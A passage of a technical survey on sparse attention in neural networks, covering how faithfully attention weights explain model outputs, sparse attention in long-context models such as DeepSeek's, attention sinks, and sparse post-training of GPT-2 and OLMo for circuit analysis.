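All these comparisons rely on importance scores that are themselves estimates. Pandey and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial tasks in which one of nine segments, the foreground, determines the label. The other eight are background segments drawn at random. The training data include the label but don't identify the foreground segment.

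In the more realistic task, the segments are small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes. The label is the class of the foreground photograph, which shows a car, a plane or a bird. The background photographs come from the other seven classes. A focus network gives each photograph a score, the attention function turns the nine scores into weights, and a classification network predicts the label from the weighted average.

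FT (for "focus true") measures interpretability as the share of inputs on which the focus network scores the foreground segment higher than every background segment. With nine segments, random scores would give an FT of 11%. FT depends only on which segment scores highest, so a model can have a high FT and still give weight to several background segments.

The experiments covered three ways of encouraging sparsity. Sparsemax replaces softmax. An entropy penalty keeps softmax but penalizes widely spread weight during training. Hard attention passes a single segment to the classification network. The experiments also included spherical softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the square of its score and so gives an exact zero only if the score is zero. The results are averages over up to three training runs. A segment counts as active if its weight is above 0.01.

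| Attention | Accuracy, averaging the photographs (%) | FT (%) | Active segments | Accuracy, averaging internal vectors (%) | FT (%) | Active segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 4.2 | 95.1 | 86.2 | 4.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 3.5 | 95.4 | 83.6 | 3.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 1.9 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 2.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 2.6 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 4.8 |
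| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 1.3 | 74.5 | 86.5 | 1.5 |

Sparse attention most clearly beat softmax at finding the relevant input when the network averaged the photographs themselves. In that case, sparsemax raised FT by almost 12 points with no loss of accuracy. Pandey and colleagues had noticed that when a model was accurate but focused on the wrong segment, its attention was usually spread out. A classification network can learn to recognise the label from a blend of several photographs, so training does little to improve the focus network. If only one or two photographs are active, the right one has to be among them for the network to classify reliably.

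The advantage disappeared when the network averaged the vectors from the focus network's sixth layer, which is closer to how attention works in practice. Sparsemax then scored slightly below softmax on both accuracy and FT. The entropy penalty reduced the number of active segments in both versions without a real gain in FT. In the second version, spherical softmax had the highest FT even though it had as many active segments as ordinary softmax, so having few active segments is evidently not the same as finding the right one.

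Sparsemax didn't help on the simpler task either, in which each segment is a point on a plane. FT was 77.1% with sparsemax and 77.8% with softmax when the network averaged the points, and 87.2% and 87.0%, respectively, when it averaged internal vectors. For hard attention on this task, the paper reports an accuracy of 97.3% and an FT of 12.1%. These figures are difficult to reconcile, because a classifier with that FT would receive a background point about seven times out of eight. With so little useful information, it could hardly be right more than half the time.

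Pandey and colleagues also studied an existing photo-captioning model that uses dense attention over 196 image patches. When the model wrote a word such as "dog", they compared its attention with a box that people had drawn around the dog. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.54. Keeping only the 20 patches with the largest weights, all set to the same value, reduced it to 0.43, and 20 random patches gave 0.24. The drop is probably only weak evidence against short lists, because many objects cover more than 20 patches. It shows that a selection can score lower on a measure of overlap simply because it is small, as also happens with tau-b.

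### How the results fit together

Treviso and Martins found that a program could usually predict a classifier's answer from the words at the active positions. Meister and colleagues found that attention was often a poor guide to which words influenced the answer. Both findings can be true of the same model. For example, a BiLSTM might put all its attention on the vector at "boring" in the review "The slow plot gets boring". A program given only that word would correctly predict the answer "negative". But the vectors at "boring" and "gets" both contain information from "slow". If someone deletes "boring", the model can attend to "gets" instead and its prediction hardly changes, so "boring" gets a low importance score.

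Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment supports this account. They gave a BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word separately. The weights helped that network, so they marked words that are informative about the label, which is what a reader needs, but these are not necessarily the words that the BiLSTM itself depended on.

Pandey and colleagues asked whether attention picks out the right segment when each segment has its own vector. In their task, no photograph influences another's vector before the attention step, so the mixing that Meister and colleagues measured can't occur, and a weight on the car photograph concerns only that photograph. The gain from sparsemax in one version of the task therefore shows that sparsity can improve the choice of vectors, but this result doesn't extend to models whose vectors already contain information from one another.

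Encoding each piece of text separately would be one way to ensure that an active alignment to a piece carries information only from that piece. Swanson and colleagues did this for whole sentences when they matched documents, and Niculae and Martins did it for single words in a small network. In text classification, however, it lowers accuracy. When Serrano and Smith removed the recurrent encoder from their single-attention-layer models, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.3% on questions from Yahoo Answers and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon reviews with five possible ratings. A transformer can't avoid mixing information between tokens, since each of its layers exists partly to do that. Interpreting its attention therefore means following information through several layers, which is closer to what studies of circuits attempt.

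Later work has looked more at how people respond to attention as an explanation than at how faithful it is. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks in which attention correlates well with feature importance, and tested whether showing attention to people increased their trust in and reliance on the model. They concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation even for these tasks. However, trust differs from faithfulness, and people can reasonably distrust a model because an accurate explanation reveals a fault in it.

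*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) found that training with a penalty that encourages sparse attention can make the weights more plausible to people. Training partly on human highlights made attention more plausible without lowering performance, which the sparsity penalty did not do. Attention was less plausible when the encoder mixed words through many layers, which suggests that mixing makes attention less convincing to people as well as harder to trace back to particular words.

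## Attention limited for speed in long-context language models

The classifiers in those tests mostly processed a sentence or a single review. Some language models now accept a million tokens, and dense attention at that length takes so much computation that developers remove alignments to reduce it. Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Sparse Frontier*, counted over 150 papers with "sparse attention" in the title between January 2025 and January 2026. Few people try to interpret the attention of these models, but the results show how many alignments a large model can do without.

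### Top-k attention in DeepSeek-V3.2

Top-k attention keeps only the k highest-scoring earlier tokens for each query. Computing all the ordinary attention scores first would save little, so a practical version needs a cheaper way to choose. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company of the same name, describes one called DeepSeek Sparse Attention. It adds a small component, the lightning indexer, which works as follows:

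1. The indexer has a few heads of its own, which use low-precision arithmetic. Each takes the dot product of the current token's query and every earlier token's key.
2. The indexer replaces negative results with zero, multiplies each head's result by a weight that depends on the current token, and adds up the heads. This gives each earlier token an index score.
3. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores.
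4. The main attention heads compute their usual scores and softmax weights over those 2,048 tokens only.

In symbols, with j for the indexer's heads and s for an earlier token:

index score of s = the sum over j of wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

Here is an invented case with two indexer heads and a k of 2.

| Earlier token | Dot product, head 1 (weight 0.7) | Dot product, head 2 (weight 0.3) | Index score | Kept? |
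|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 | Yes |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | No |
| D | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | No |

If a main attention head then scores A at 1 and B at 2, its weights are 0.27 and 0.73. B gets more weight even though A had the higher index score, because the index scores only determine which tokens the head can attend to.

In a text of 131,072 tokens (128K), the last token has 2,048 active alignments per head, 1/64 of those possible. In a text of 2,048 tokens or fewer, the model drops no alignments. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, but each score takes much less computation than an ordinary attention score.

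DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate dense attention. It started from a finished dense model, froze it, and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps. For each query, the target was the dense attention weights, added up over all heads and rescaled to sum to one. DeepSeek then turned on the selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, on about 944 billion tokens. Even in this stage, the indexer was trained only to match the attention weights, not to reduce the error in predicting the next token.

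According to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, at a context of 32,000 tokens, processing a million tokens cost about $0.10 with the sparse model and $0.60 with its dense predecessor. At 128,000 tokens, it cost $0.30 with the sparse model and $2.30 with the dense one.

### What the limit costs in accuracy

DeepSeek compared V3.2-Exp, an experimental model with sparse attention, with the dense V3.1-Terminus on 14 benchmarks, after matching their training configurations. V3.2-Exp scored higher on seven, lower on six and the same on one.

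| Benchmark | What it tests | Dense (%) | Sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 76.1 | 74.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 88.4 | 89.3 |
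| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| BrowseComp-zh | The same in Chinese | 45.0 | 47.9 |

The limit removes the most alignments on long inputs, yet *DeepSeek-V3.2* cites an independent test of reasoning over long documents on which the sparse model did slightly better than the one without the limit, by four points. The sparse model had trained on nearly a trillion more tokens, which could hide a small loss. Still, a large model evidently doesn't need most of its alignments on long texts, at least if it has time to adapt to losing them.

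Nawrot and colleagues applied six sparse attention methods, with no further training, to models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from three families. The inputs had 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the methods skipped up to 95% of the token pairs. With equal compute, large sparse models did better than small dense ones. Models also tolerated more sparsity on longer inputs, so they consider the fixed attention budgets in current products suboptimal.

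The losses depended on the task. The nine tasks included looking up four values in a long list, naming the ten most frequent words, and finding the chapters of a story in which nobody buys anything. While a model reads its prompt, the practical methods either select individual tokens for all queries at once or match blocks of queries with blocks of keys. Neither approach worked on every task. Choosing separately for each query was more reliable, but without a trained indexer it was practical only while the model was writing its answer.

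Earlier research cited by Nawrot and colleagues found that attention is fairly concentrated in retrieval tasks and more evenly spread in reasoning tasks, which makes reasoning harder for sparse methods. The two largest drops in DeepSeek's table are on hard reasoning questions, which is consistent with this finding, but the gain on AIME is not. Counting words should be difficult for a similar reason, since every occurrence matters and little can be discarded.

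### How newer models have changed the design

DeepSeek has since changed what its models select and in how many layers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), about half the layers compress the text to one entry per four tokens, then keep the top 512 entries in the smaller model or 1,024 in the larger one. The other layers compress every 128 tokens into one entry and use dense attention over all the entries, which gives about 7,800 active alignments per head for a text of a million tokens. Queries also attend to the 128 most recent tokens individually.

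Compression makes the selected entries harder to interpret. Neighbouring entries overlap, so each one blends eight tokens, and every number in its vector has its own set of mixing weights. An active alignment to an entry therefore doesn't identify a single token, and a token's contribution to the entry can't be given as a single weight.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that partly reverses this. Half its layers compress nothing, and most of the others compress only two tokens into one, without overlap. The model keeps 512 entries per query and used sparse attention throughout training. Another new feature is that most layers reuse a selection made by an earlier layer, so the model makes only eight selections for each token it writes, although it has 40 layers with 64 heads each. Sharing a single selection across the whole network would save more, but according to the report,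 this limits performance.

Both of these models also differ from their predecessors in size and training data, so their benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how much sparsity hurts performance than the comparison between V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp.

### Why softmax weights spread out

Long inputs make dense attention require more computation, and they also let the small weights on irrelevant tokens add up. For example, if one relevant token has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0, the combined weight on the others grows as the input gets longer.

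| Tokens in the text | Softmax weight on the relevant token | 1.5-entmax weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 100% |

Researchers call this dispersion. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) describes it with normalised entropy, the measure that Meister and colleagues used for the influence of words. If the scores stay within fixed limits, the normalised entropy of softmax weights approaches 1 as the text grows, meaning the weights approach an even spread. A model could prevent this only by widening the gaps between scores. To keep 60% of the weight on the relevant token in a text of 100,000 tokens, the gap would have to grow from 5 to about 12.

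Entmax can avoid dispersion. With 1.5-entmax, a token whose score is at least 2 higher than every other token's gets all the attention weight, however many tokens there are. An irrelevant token added to the text always takes some weight from the rest under softmax, but may take none under entmax.

That protection depends on the scores. If the relevant token scores only 1 point above the rest in a text of 10,000 tokens, 1.5-entmax keeps all 10,000 active and gives the relevant one 26% of the attention. Vasylenko and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if the number of active tokens grows more slowly than the text.

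Entmax may also become too selective on longer texts, which tend to contain more extreme scores, and drop tokens that the model needs. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore developed adaptive-scalable entmax, which adds a multiplier that depends on the length of the text and the content of the query, with separate settings for each head.

### Entmax on long inputs

They trained small models on short texts and tested them on much longer ones. In the recall task, a model trained on sequences of 64 tokens saw pairs of keys and values and had to return the values for certain keys. In the other task, language models with 420 million parameters, trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, had to find an item hidden in filler text. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

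| Attention | Recall, 16,384 tokens | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Hidden item, 8,000 tokens | Hidden item, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Softmax, scores scaled by length | 90.6 | 26.7 | 92.0 | 75.2 |
| Entmax | 66.8 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive-scalable entmax | 99.0 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 97.4 |

Exact zeros alone helped little here. Plain entmax did worse than softmax on recall at 16,384 tokens, and both almost always failed to find the hidden item at 16,000. Scaling the scores, which leaves every alignment active, raised softmax from 0.8% to 75.2%. Combining exact zeros with scaling gave the best results, but it reached only 25.4% at 8,000 tokens on a harder version of the hidden-item task.

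Top-k attention with k = 32 scored 99.9% on recall at 128 tokens but 6.2% at 256. This result doesn't apply to DeepSeek's model, because that model is far larger and was trained on long texts, but it shows how badly a fixed k can fail at lengths a model wasn't trained on.

In these models, half the heads subtract a penalty that grows with distance, so every token beyond a certain point gets a weight of exactly zero. A zero in those heads may therefore mean only that the token is far away.

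*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) used entmax to make a large language model faster. It summarises each block of tokens as one vector, applies entmax to the summaries, and then applies softmax over all the tokens in the blocks that received any weight. A query can select many blocks or very few. Gradients also flow through the choice of blocks, so the model can learn from its prediction errors which blocks to select.

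Huang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to dense attention with 75% of the alignments removed, and speeds up to 3.3 times that of FlashAttention-3, a fast program for dense attention. They also got a better balance of accuracy and sparsity than two methods that select the top k blocks. But a quarter of a 16,000-token text is still 4,000 tokens, and every token in a selected block is active, even if it wasn't the reason the block was selected.

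### Attention sinks

Language models tend to put most of their attention on the first token, which may only mark the start of the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but holds little information. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. Separators and punctuation can also be sinks, as can patches of plain background in models that process images.

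A common explanation is that softmax weights have to sum to one. For example, a head that attends from adjectives to the nouns they describe has no relevant target when the current token isn't an adjective, but its weight must still go somewhere. If the first token's value vector is short, putting the weight there adds almost nothing to the output, but the plot still shows a strong link to that token.

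Sparse attention doesn't eliminate attention sinks by itself. Top-k attention applies softmax to the tokens it keeps, so their weights also sum to one. An entmax head with no relevant token to attend to could put all its weight on the first token. It would then have only one active alignment, the fewest possible, but a reader would learn nothing about the text from it. DeepSeek's indexer probably learns to keep sinks too, because it is trained to match the total attention each token receives.

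A head needs a way to leave its weight unspent, as it can in Zhang and colleagues' rectified linear attention. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps softmax but adds one learned number per head, the sink logit, to the calculation:

weight of token s = e^(score of s) / (the sum of e^(score) over all tokens + e^(sink logit))

With a sink logit of 3 and three irrelevant tokens that all score 0, each token gets a weight of 0.04, for a total of 0.13. If one of them scores 6 instead, that token gets a weight of 0.95. The total therefore shows whether the head found a relevant token. Learned gates on a head's output have a similar effect, and *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites a study in which such gates cut the first token's share of attention from 47% to under 5%.

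### Whether the selected tokens explain the output

None of the evaluations described in this section tests that. *DeepSeek-V3.2* assesses its sparse attention by benchmark scores, user preferences and cost. Nawrot and colleagues measure accuracy for a given amount of computation, and Vasylenko and colleagues measure accuracy on longer texts.

The model scores about as well on the benchmarks when each query attends to only 2,048 tokens, which shows that each layer works with its own selection. It doesn't show that the tokens the final query selects are sufficient for the answer, because a token that query never selects can still affect the answer through the vector of one it does select. To test sufficiency, one would have to delete the unselected tokens from the prompt and run the model again.

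The indexer's training is another reason for doubt. The indexer learns to predict how much attention a token will receive, but attention was often a poor guide to influence in the tests by Jain and Wallace and by Meister and colleagues. Its training target also ignores the value vectors, which determine how much a given weight contributes. And because the target sums attention across all the heads, the list doesn't show which head attended to which token.

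In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, Singh (2026) cautions that seeing attention weights is different from having a faithful causal explanation. He rated 21 methods for interpretability on a ten-point scale, giving 6 to standard dense attention and 7 to Longformer and BigBird, which restrict most tokens to a local window. Singh was the only rater and allowed for an error of one point either way, so the ratings don't establish that the sparse methods are easier to interpret.

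The lists are also far too long for a person to check. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash generates one token of an answer about a long document, its heads have about 1.6 million active alignments. Layers reuse selections, so a reader would have to go through only eight lists of 512 entries, but at one second per entry that would still take 68 minutes for that one token.

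## Sparse post-training of GPT-2 and OLMo

DeepSeek's sparse attention saves computation but leaves far too many active alignments for anyone to read. Draye and colleagues instead used sparsity to make language models easier to study. They further trained two existing models, the smallest GPT-2 and the open 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B, to switch off as many attention edges as possible while predicting text about as well as before. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its edges and OLMo kept 0.44%.

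### A gate on every edge

The method comes from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), which introduced a transformer that predicts how objects will move. Each token stands for one object, such as the ball or a paddle in the video game Pong. An edge from the ball to a paddle should mean that the ball affects what the paddle does next.

Every edge has a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). The dot product of the query and the key sets the probability that the gate opens, and the gate then multiplies the ordinary softmax weight:

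chance that the gate opens = sigmoid(q · k)

weight = gate × softmax weight

The sigmoid keeps the chance between 0 and 1. The table below reuses the sentence pair about the sleeping dog, with invented dot products. Each key has four entries, so we halve the dot products before applying softmax. For the last column, we assume that every gate takes its more likely state.

| Query | Key | Dot product | Chance that the gate opens | Softmax weight | Gated weight |
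|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | The | −2 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0 |
| animal | dog | 2 | 0.881 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| animal | sleeps | −4 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0 |
| An | The | −4 | 0.018 | 0.576 | 0 |
| An | dog | −6 | 0.002 | 0.212 | 0 |
| An | sleeps | −6 | 0.002 | 0.212 | 0 |

The word "An" attends to nothing, which sparsemax wouldn't allow because its weights must sum to one. A gate depends on its own score regardless of the others, so adding 10 to every dot product in the table would open nearly every gate but leave the softmax weights unchanged.

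The weight on "dog" stays at 0.844 instead of rising to 1 because words with closed gates still count in the softmax total. If the score of "The" rose slightly, the weight on "dog" would fall even with the gate on "The" closed. A closed gate therefore blocks a word's value vector, but not quite all of its influence.

During training, the network samples each gate according to its probability. The forward pass uses an exact 0 or 1, while the backward pass treats the gate as a continuous value between them. A closed gate can therefore still receive a gradient and reopen, unlike an inactive word under sparsemax.

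### A penalty with a target for the loss

To reduce the number of open gates, the method adds their expected number to the training loss. This number is the sum of the gates' probabilities of being open, which is 1.04 for the six edges in the table. Because these probabilities change smoothly with the scores, training can lower the sum in small steps.

The difficulty is deciding how much an open gate should cost. Lei and colleagues found that their model was sensitive to this choice, and that too high a cost left it with no connections at all. They therefore set a target for the prediction error and let training adjust the balance. Draye and colleagues did the same with cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the true next token a high probability. In their version, training looks for the model that minimises, and the multiplier λ that maximises:

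expected open gates in all layers + λ × (loss − target)

Training alternates between the model and λ, with the following effects:

1. If the loss is below the target, the bracket is negative and λ falls. Prediction errors now count for less, so closing gates becomes the better way to lower the total.
2. Closing gates eventually removes something the model needs, and the loss rises.
3. Once the loss is above the target, λ rises. Prediction counts for more, and the model reopens gates or finds another way to do the same work.
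4. The loss settles near the target while the number of open gates keeps falling.

For GPT-2, the target loss was 3.50 and the step size for λ was 0.1. With plain gradient steps, a loss of 3.60 would raise λ by 0.01 per step, and a loss of 3.48 would lower it by 0.002. OLMo's training curves show that the pressure towards sparsity grew slowly overall, as expected. When the loss suddenly jumped after about 100,000 of the 400,000 steps, the pressure eased until the model had recovered.

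### What SPARTAN found where the right edges are known

Lei and colleagues could check their edges against the true ones, because in a simulated game the programmer knows which objects affect which. They argue that a dense transformer predicts well as long as the right object gets some weight, and nothing stops it from giving weight to the others too. With a penalty on edges, an unnecessary edge increases the loss and a missing edge makes the prediction worse, so the correct edges alone should give the lowest total loss.

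They compared the model with a dense transformer whose edges they obtained by applying a cutoff to the attention weights. The edge error is the number of edges that would have to change to give the correct graph.

| Test | Prediction error, SPARTAN | Prediction error, dense | Edge error, SPARTAN | Edge error, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| CREATE (simulated physics) | 246.6 | 265.5 | 1.17 | 6.29 |
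| Traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 6.84 | 10.6 |

The sparse model predicted about as well as the dense model or slightly better, and its edges were much closer to the truth in both simulations. The comparison gave the dense model an advantage, since Lei and colleagues chose the cutoff that minimised its edge error. For traffic, the "truth" is a set of human labels, which they describe as subjective.

This is some of the best evidence that limiting alignments can make them more accurate. But each object starts with its own vector, so an edge to the ball concerns only the ball, at least in the first layer. In a language model, words lose that separation as soon as attention starts mixing their vectors.

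SPARTAN also accounts for indirect influence. If the ball affects the paddle in one layer and the paddle affects the score in the next, the ball affects the score without any edge between them. Lei and colleagues multiply the gate tables of successive layers to count all such paths, then penalise the paths instead of the individual edges. Draye and colleagues add up the open gates in each layer, so their penalty doesn't separately count the indirect paths that those gates create.

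### Nine edges per head

GPT-2 was trained on passages of 64 tokens, so each head's attention map has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. If 0.22% of these are active, the average head has about nine active edges. But GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, so only 2,080 of the entries are possible edges. If the percentage refers to these, the average is between four and five. Even with nine per head, all 144 heads together have about 1,300 active edges, compared with 300,000 in the dense model.

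Top-k attention could not reach this few active edges, because even with k set to 1, each of the 64 queries would keep one key, leaving 64 active edges in every head. This lends some support to Draye and colleagues' objection to a fixed k. In their sparse GPT-2, several heads were almost entirely inactive on a sample sentence, while others kept a regular pattern, such as a diagonal line of edges.

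Attention sinks also became much rarer. In the dense GPT-2, the share of attention going to the start-of-text token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse model, it is noticeable only in the first three layers and is practically zero from the sixth layer onward. A gated head does not have to distribute all of its attention weight, and the penalty discourages useless edges.

Draye and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one dense and one with a sparsity penalty. Both got the example sums right. The dense model spread its attention widely. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attended to the digits that had to be added, and the next layer attended to the carried digit only when there was something to carry. A person can recognise the addition method taught in school from these attention edges alone.

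OLMo's training passages had 512 tokens, so 0.44% of the map is about 1,150 edges per head. Across its 1,024 heads, that makes around 1.2 million active edges, or about half that if the percentage counts only possible edges. Nobody could read them all, so the case for readability at this size depends on whether any one task uses only a few of them.

### "Without sacrificing performance"

Draye and colleagues state that their method makes attention sparse "without sacrificing performance". The losses are close but not equal. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

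| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Perplexity before | Perplexity at the target | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 2% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 4% |

The target losses were slightly above the original losses, so the method allowed a small increase from the start. This increase is modest given that the method removed more than 99.5% of the edges. The sparse OLMo stayed close to the original on several benchmarks, but "with little loss of performance" would be a more accurate description.

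The comparison may also favor the sparse models, because they received up to 1.2 million further training steps and the baselines appear to be the original models without this extra training. The extra steps took one powerful graphics processor a week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo. A dense model trained for as long might have reached a lower loss, which would widen the gap.

Short passages are a more serious restriction, because a model has less need for distant tokens when the whole passage is only 64 tokens long. Draye and colleagues ran one preliminary test on longer texts, using Meta's Llama 3.2 1B with a context window of 8,192 tokens. This time they trained a dense and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens.

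| Version | Active edges | Finding a sentence hidden in a long text | Finding a hidden passkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Sparse | About 0.4% | 91.9% | 92.2% |

The two versions did equally well, and because they were trained equally, this comparison is fairer than the main one. But both tasks involve finding a single item, which is easier for sparse attention than reasoning or counting. At this length, 0.4% of the attention map is still about 268,000 entries per head, so the sparse version is no easier to read through than OLMo.

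Draye and colleagues take their results to suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant. It is redundant in the sense that a model can learn to do without it, but the original model may still have been using the removed edges. Swanson and colleagues' dense model lost almost six points of accuracy when they deleted its small weights without retraining, whereas the sparse GPT-2 had more than a million training steps in which to reorganize its computation.

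### Activation patching

To find out which parts of a model matter for a task, Draye and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal activity and measures the effect. It needs two versions of a prompt. One of theirs reads "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", and a good continuation is any number from 64 to 99. The corrupted version has 1301 in place of 1363, which makes many lower numbers acceptable too. The test goes like this:

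1. Run the model on the original prompt and record how strongly it prefers right answers to wrong ones.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every attention head.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the output of one head with the stored output from the corrupted run.
4. Measure how much the preference for the right answers falls.

If the preference is 5.0 in the first step and 3.0 after the replacement, the head gets an importance score of 2.0. A head that does the same thing on both prompts gets a score of zero, since the replacement changes nothing. This usefully excludes heads that only handle the sentence's grammar, but it also makes the score depend on which corrupted prompt the researcher chose.

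The circuit is the smallest set of top-scoring parts that accounts for 90% of the preference. In the example, that set would keep the preference at 4.5 when only those parts are left in place.

On a copying task, in which the model has to continue a repeated sequence, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the dense one needed 61. Those 61 are over 40% of the dense model's heads, so identifying them barely simplifies the model. The sparse model's 9 heads were also easier to describe, because in them each token attended to a single earlier position at a fixed distance.

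Draye and colleagues then tested the models on tasks that other researchers had already studied. GPT-2 had to continue the dates above and complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to", where the right answer is "John". The second task is called indirect object identification. OLMo had a longer version of it, with added clauses about old friends and unresolved quarrels, and a programming task in which it had to supply the name of a function's argument. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

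The number of edges fell partly because training penalized every open gate. The drop in heads is more informative because the penalty did not include the number of heads, but it is much smaller. At the low end, a 1.4-fold reduction would mean studying 50 heads instead of 70.

These results are still better evidence of faithfulness than the correlations between attention and feature importance. The researchers changed the model's activity and observed the effect on its answer, so the circuits contain parts that affect the answer. They averaged over 20 prompts and at first ranked the parts separately for each prompt, which could make a circuit look smaller than one that has to serve the whole task. When they used a single ranking per task, the sparse models still had smaller circuits overall.

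### Why the size of a circuit matters

A small circuit isn't necessarily understandable, and no one was asked to explain a circuit in these tests. The better argument for counting parts is that many checks are possible only when there are few. Senthil Kumar (2026) points out in *Circuit Condensation* that proving no smaller circuit would work requires testing every subset. A computer can go through all 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs of edges in a circuit with 13 edges, but a circuit with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, too many for any computer to test.

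Circuit size is an imperfect measure. The circuit researchers recover can change with the data, the scoring method and what they substitute for the removed activity, and several different circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. Studies also count different things as edges, such as links between two tokens inside a head, between one head's output and a later head's input, or between two single neurons. We therefore can't tell which method makes models easier to understand by comparing a 97-fold reduction in one study with a 16-fold reduction in another.

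### Attribution graphs and the opposite of "large"

Activation patching shows which heads matter but not what information they pass on, so Draye and colleagues also used attribution graphs. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token on its own) using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as words for large amounts. Each graph shows the features active on one prompt as points, with lines showing how much each feature contributes to later features and to the final answer.

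Many lines run from one token to another, so attention must be carrying the information. To find which key–query pairs carry it, the researchers compute the strength of a line, recompute it without any path through a given pair, and take the difference. If the line's strength drops from 10 to 7 without the pair, the pair accounts for 3.

In the sparse model, most key–query pairs have a weight of exactly zero, so they can't account for anything and don't need testing. Skipping them cut the time for one graph from several hours to several minutes. Over ten graphs, the sparse GPT-2 needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the dense one to account for 90% of a line.

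Draye and colleagues describe one graph in detail, for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" followed by an opening quotation mark, which the model should complete with "small". They found 459 active features, kept the 82 most important, and sorted most of those into four groups related to opposites, size, quotation marks or brackets, and the answer itself. In the sparse model, five heads account for 80% of the connection between the features for "large" and the answer, while the dense model needed more than forty. The five heads all read from the position of "large" and write to the last position.

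They also asked why those five heads attend to "large". On the query side, the main influence comes from features that respond to text inside quotation marks or brackets. On the key side, it comes from features for size and for opposites, both present at the position of "large". By the time the five heads attend to that position, it already contains information from the word "opposite". Combining the features with the sparse attention is more informative here because the five active edges alone don't show this earlier influence.

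One well-chosen prompt can't show how often the method gives such a clear account. The transcoder may also misrepresent the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a toy model whose true workings are known, and finds that a transcoder can turn a process of several steps into a sum of single steps. The resulting circuit matches the model's behaviour but doesn't show how the model produces it. The direct route from "large" to "small" is the kind of short path this fault could produce, although the attention edges themselves come from the model, not the transcoder.

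### Which model the explanation is about

If an auditor wants to know why the original OLMo gave a certain answer, studying a sparse version could mislead them, because it might give the same answer for different reasons. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the dense and sparse GPT-2 on two tasks and found that 40–50% of them were the same. For individual edges, the overlap between matching heads was only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. So an explanation of the sparse model doesn't explain the original, even if the two predict text almost equally well.

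Draye and colleagues reply that they never meant to preserve the original circuits. In their view, dense models spread their computation over too many parts to be understood, and the extra training is meant to reorganise it, so differences are to be expected. This is a good answer for anyone who can use the sparse model instead of the original. A hospital, for example, could deploy and study the sparse version. But it doesn't help a regulator who has to examine a model that a company has already released.

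Even in the sparse model, a circuit that accounts for 90% of a preference leaves the other 10% unexplained, and Draye and colleagues themselves warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. The penalty also applies only to attention. The feed-forward layers can be as complicated as before, and each surviving edge might carry more information than it used to. Barez and colleagues describe something similar in models trained to have simpler neurons. The training pushed many features to very low activity, but a later step amplified them again, so the training had moved the complexity instead of removing it.

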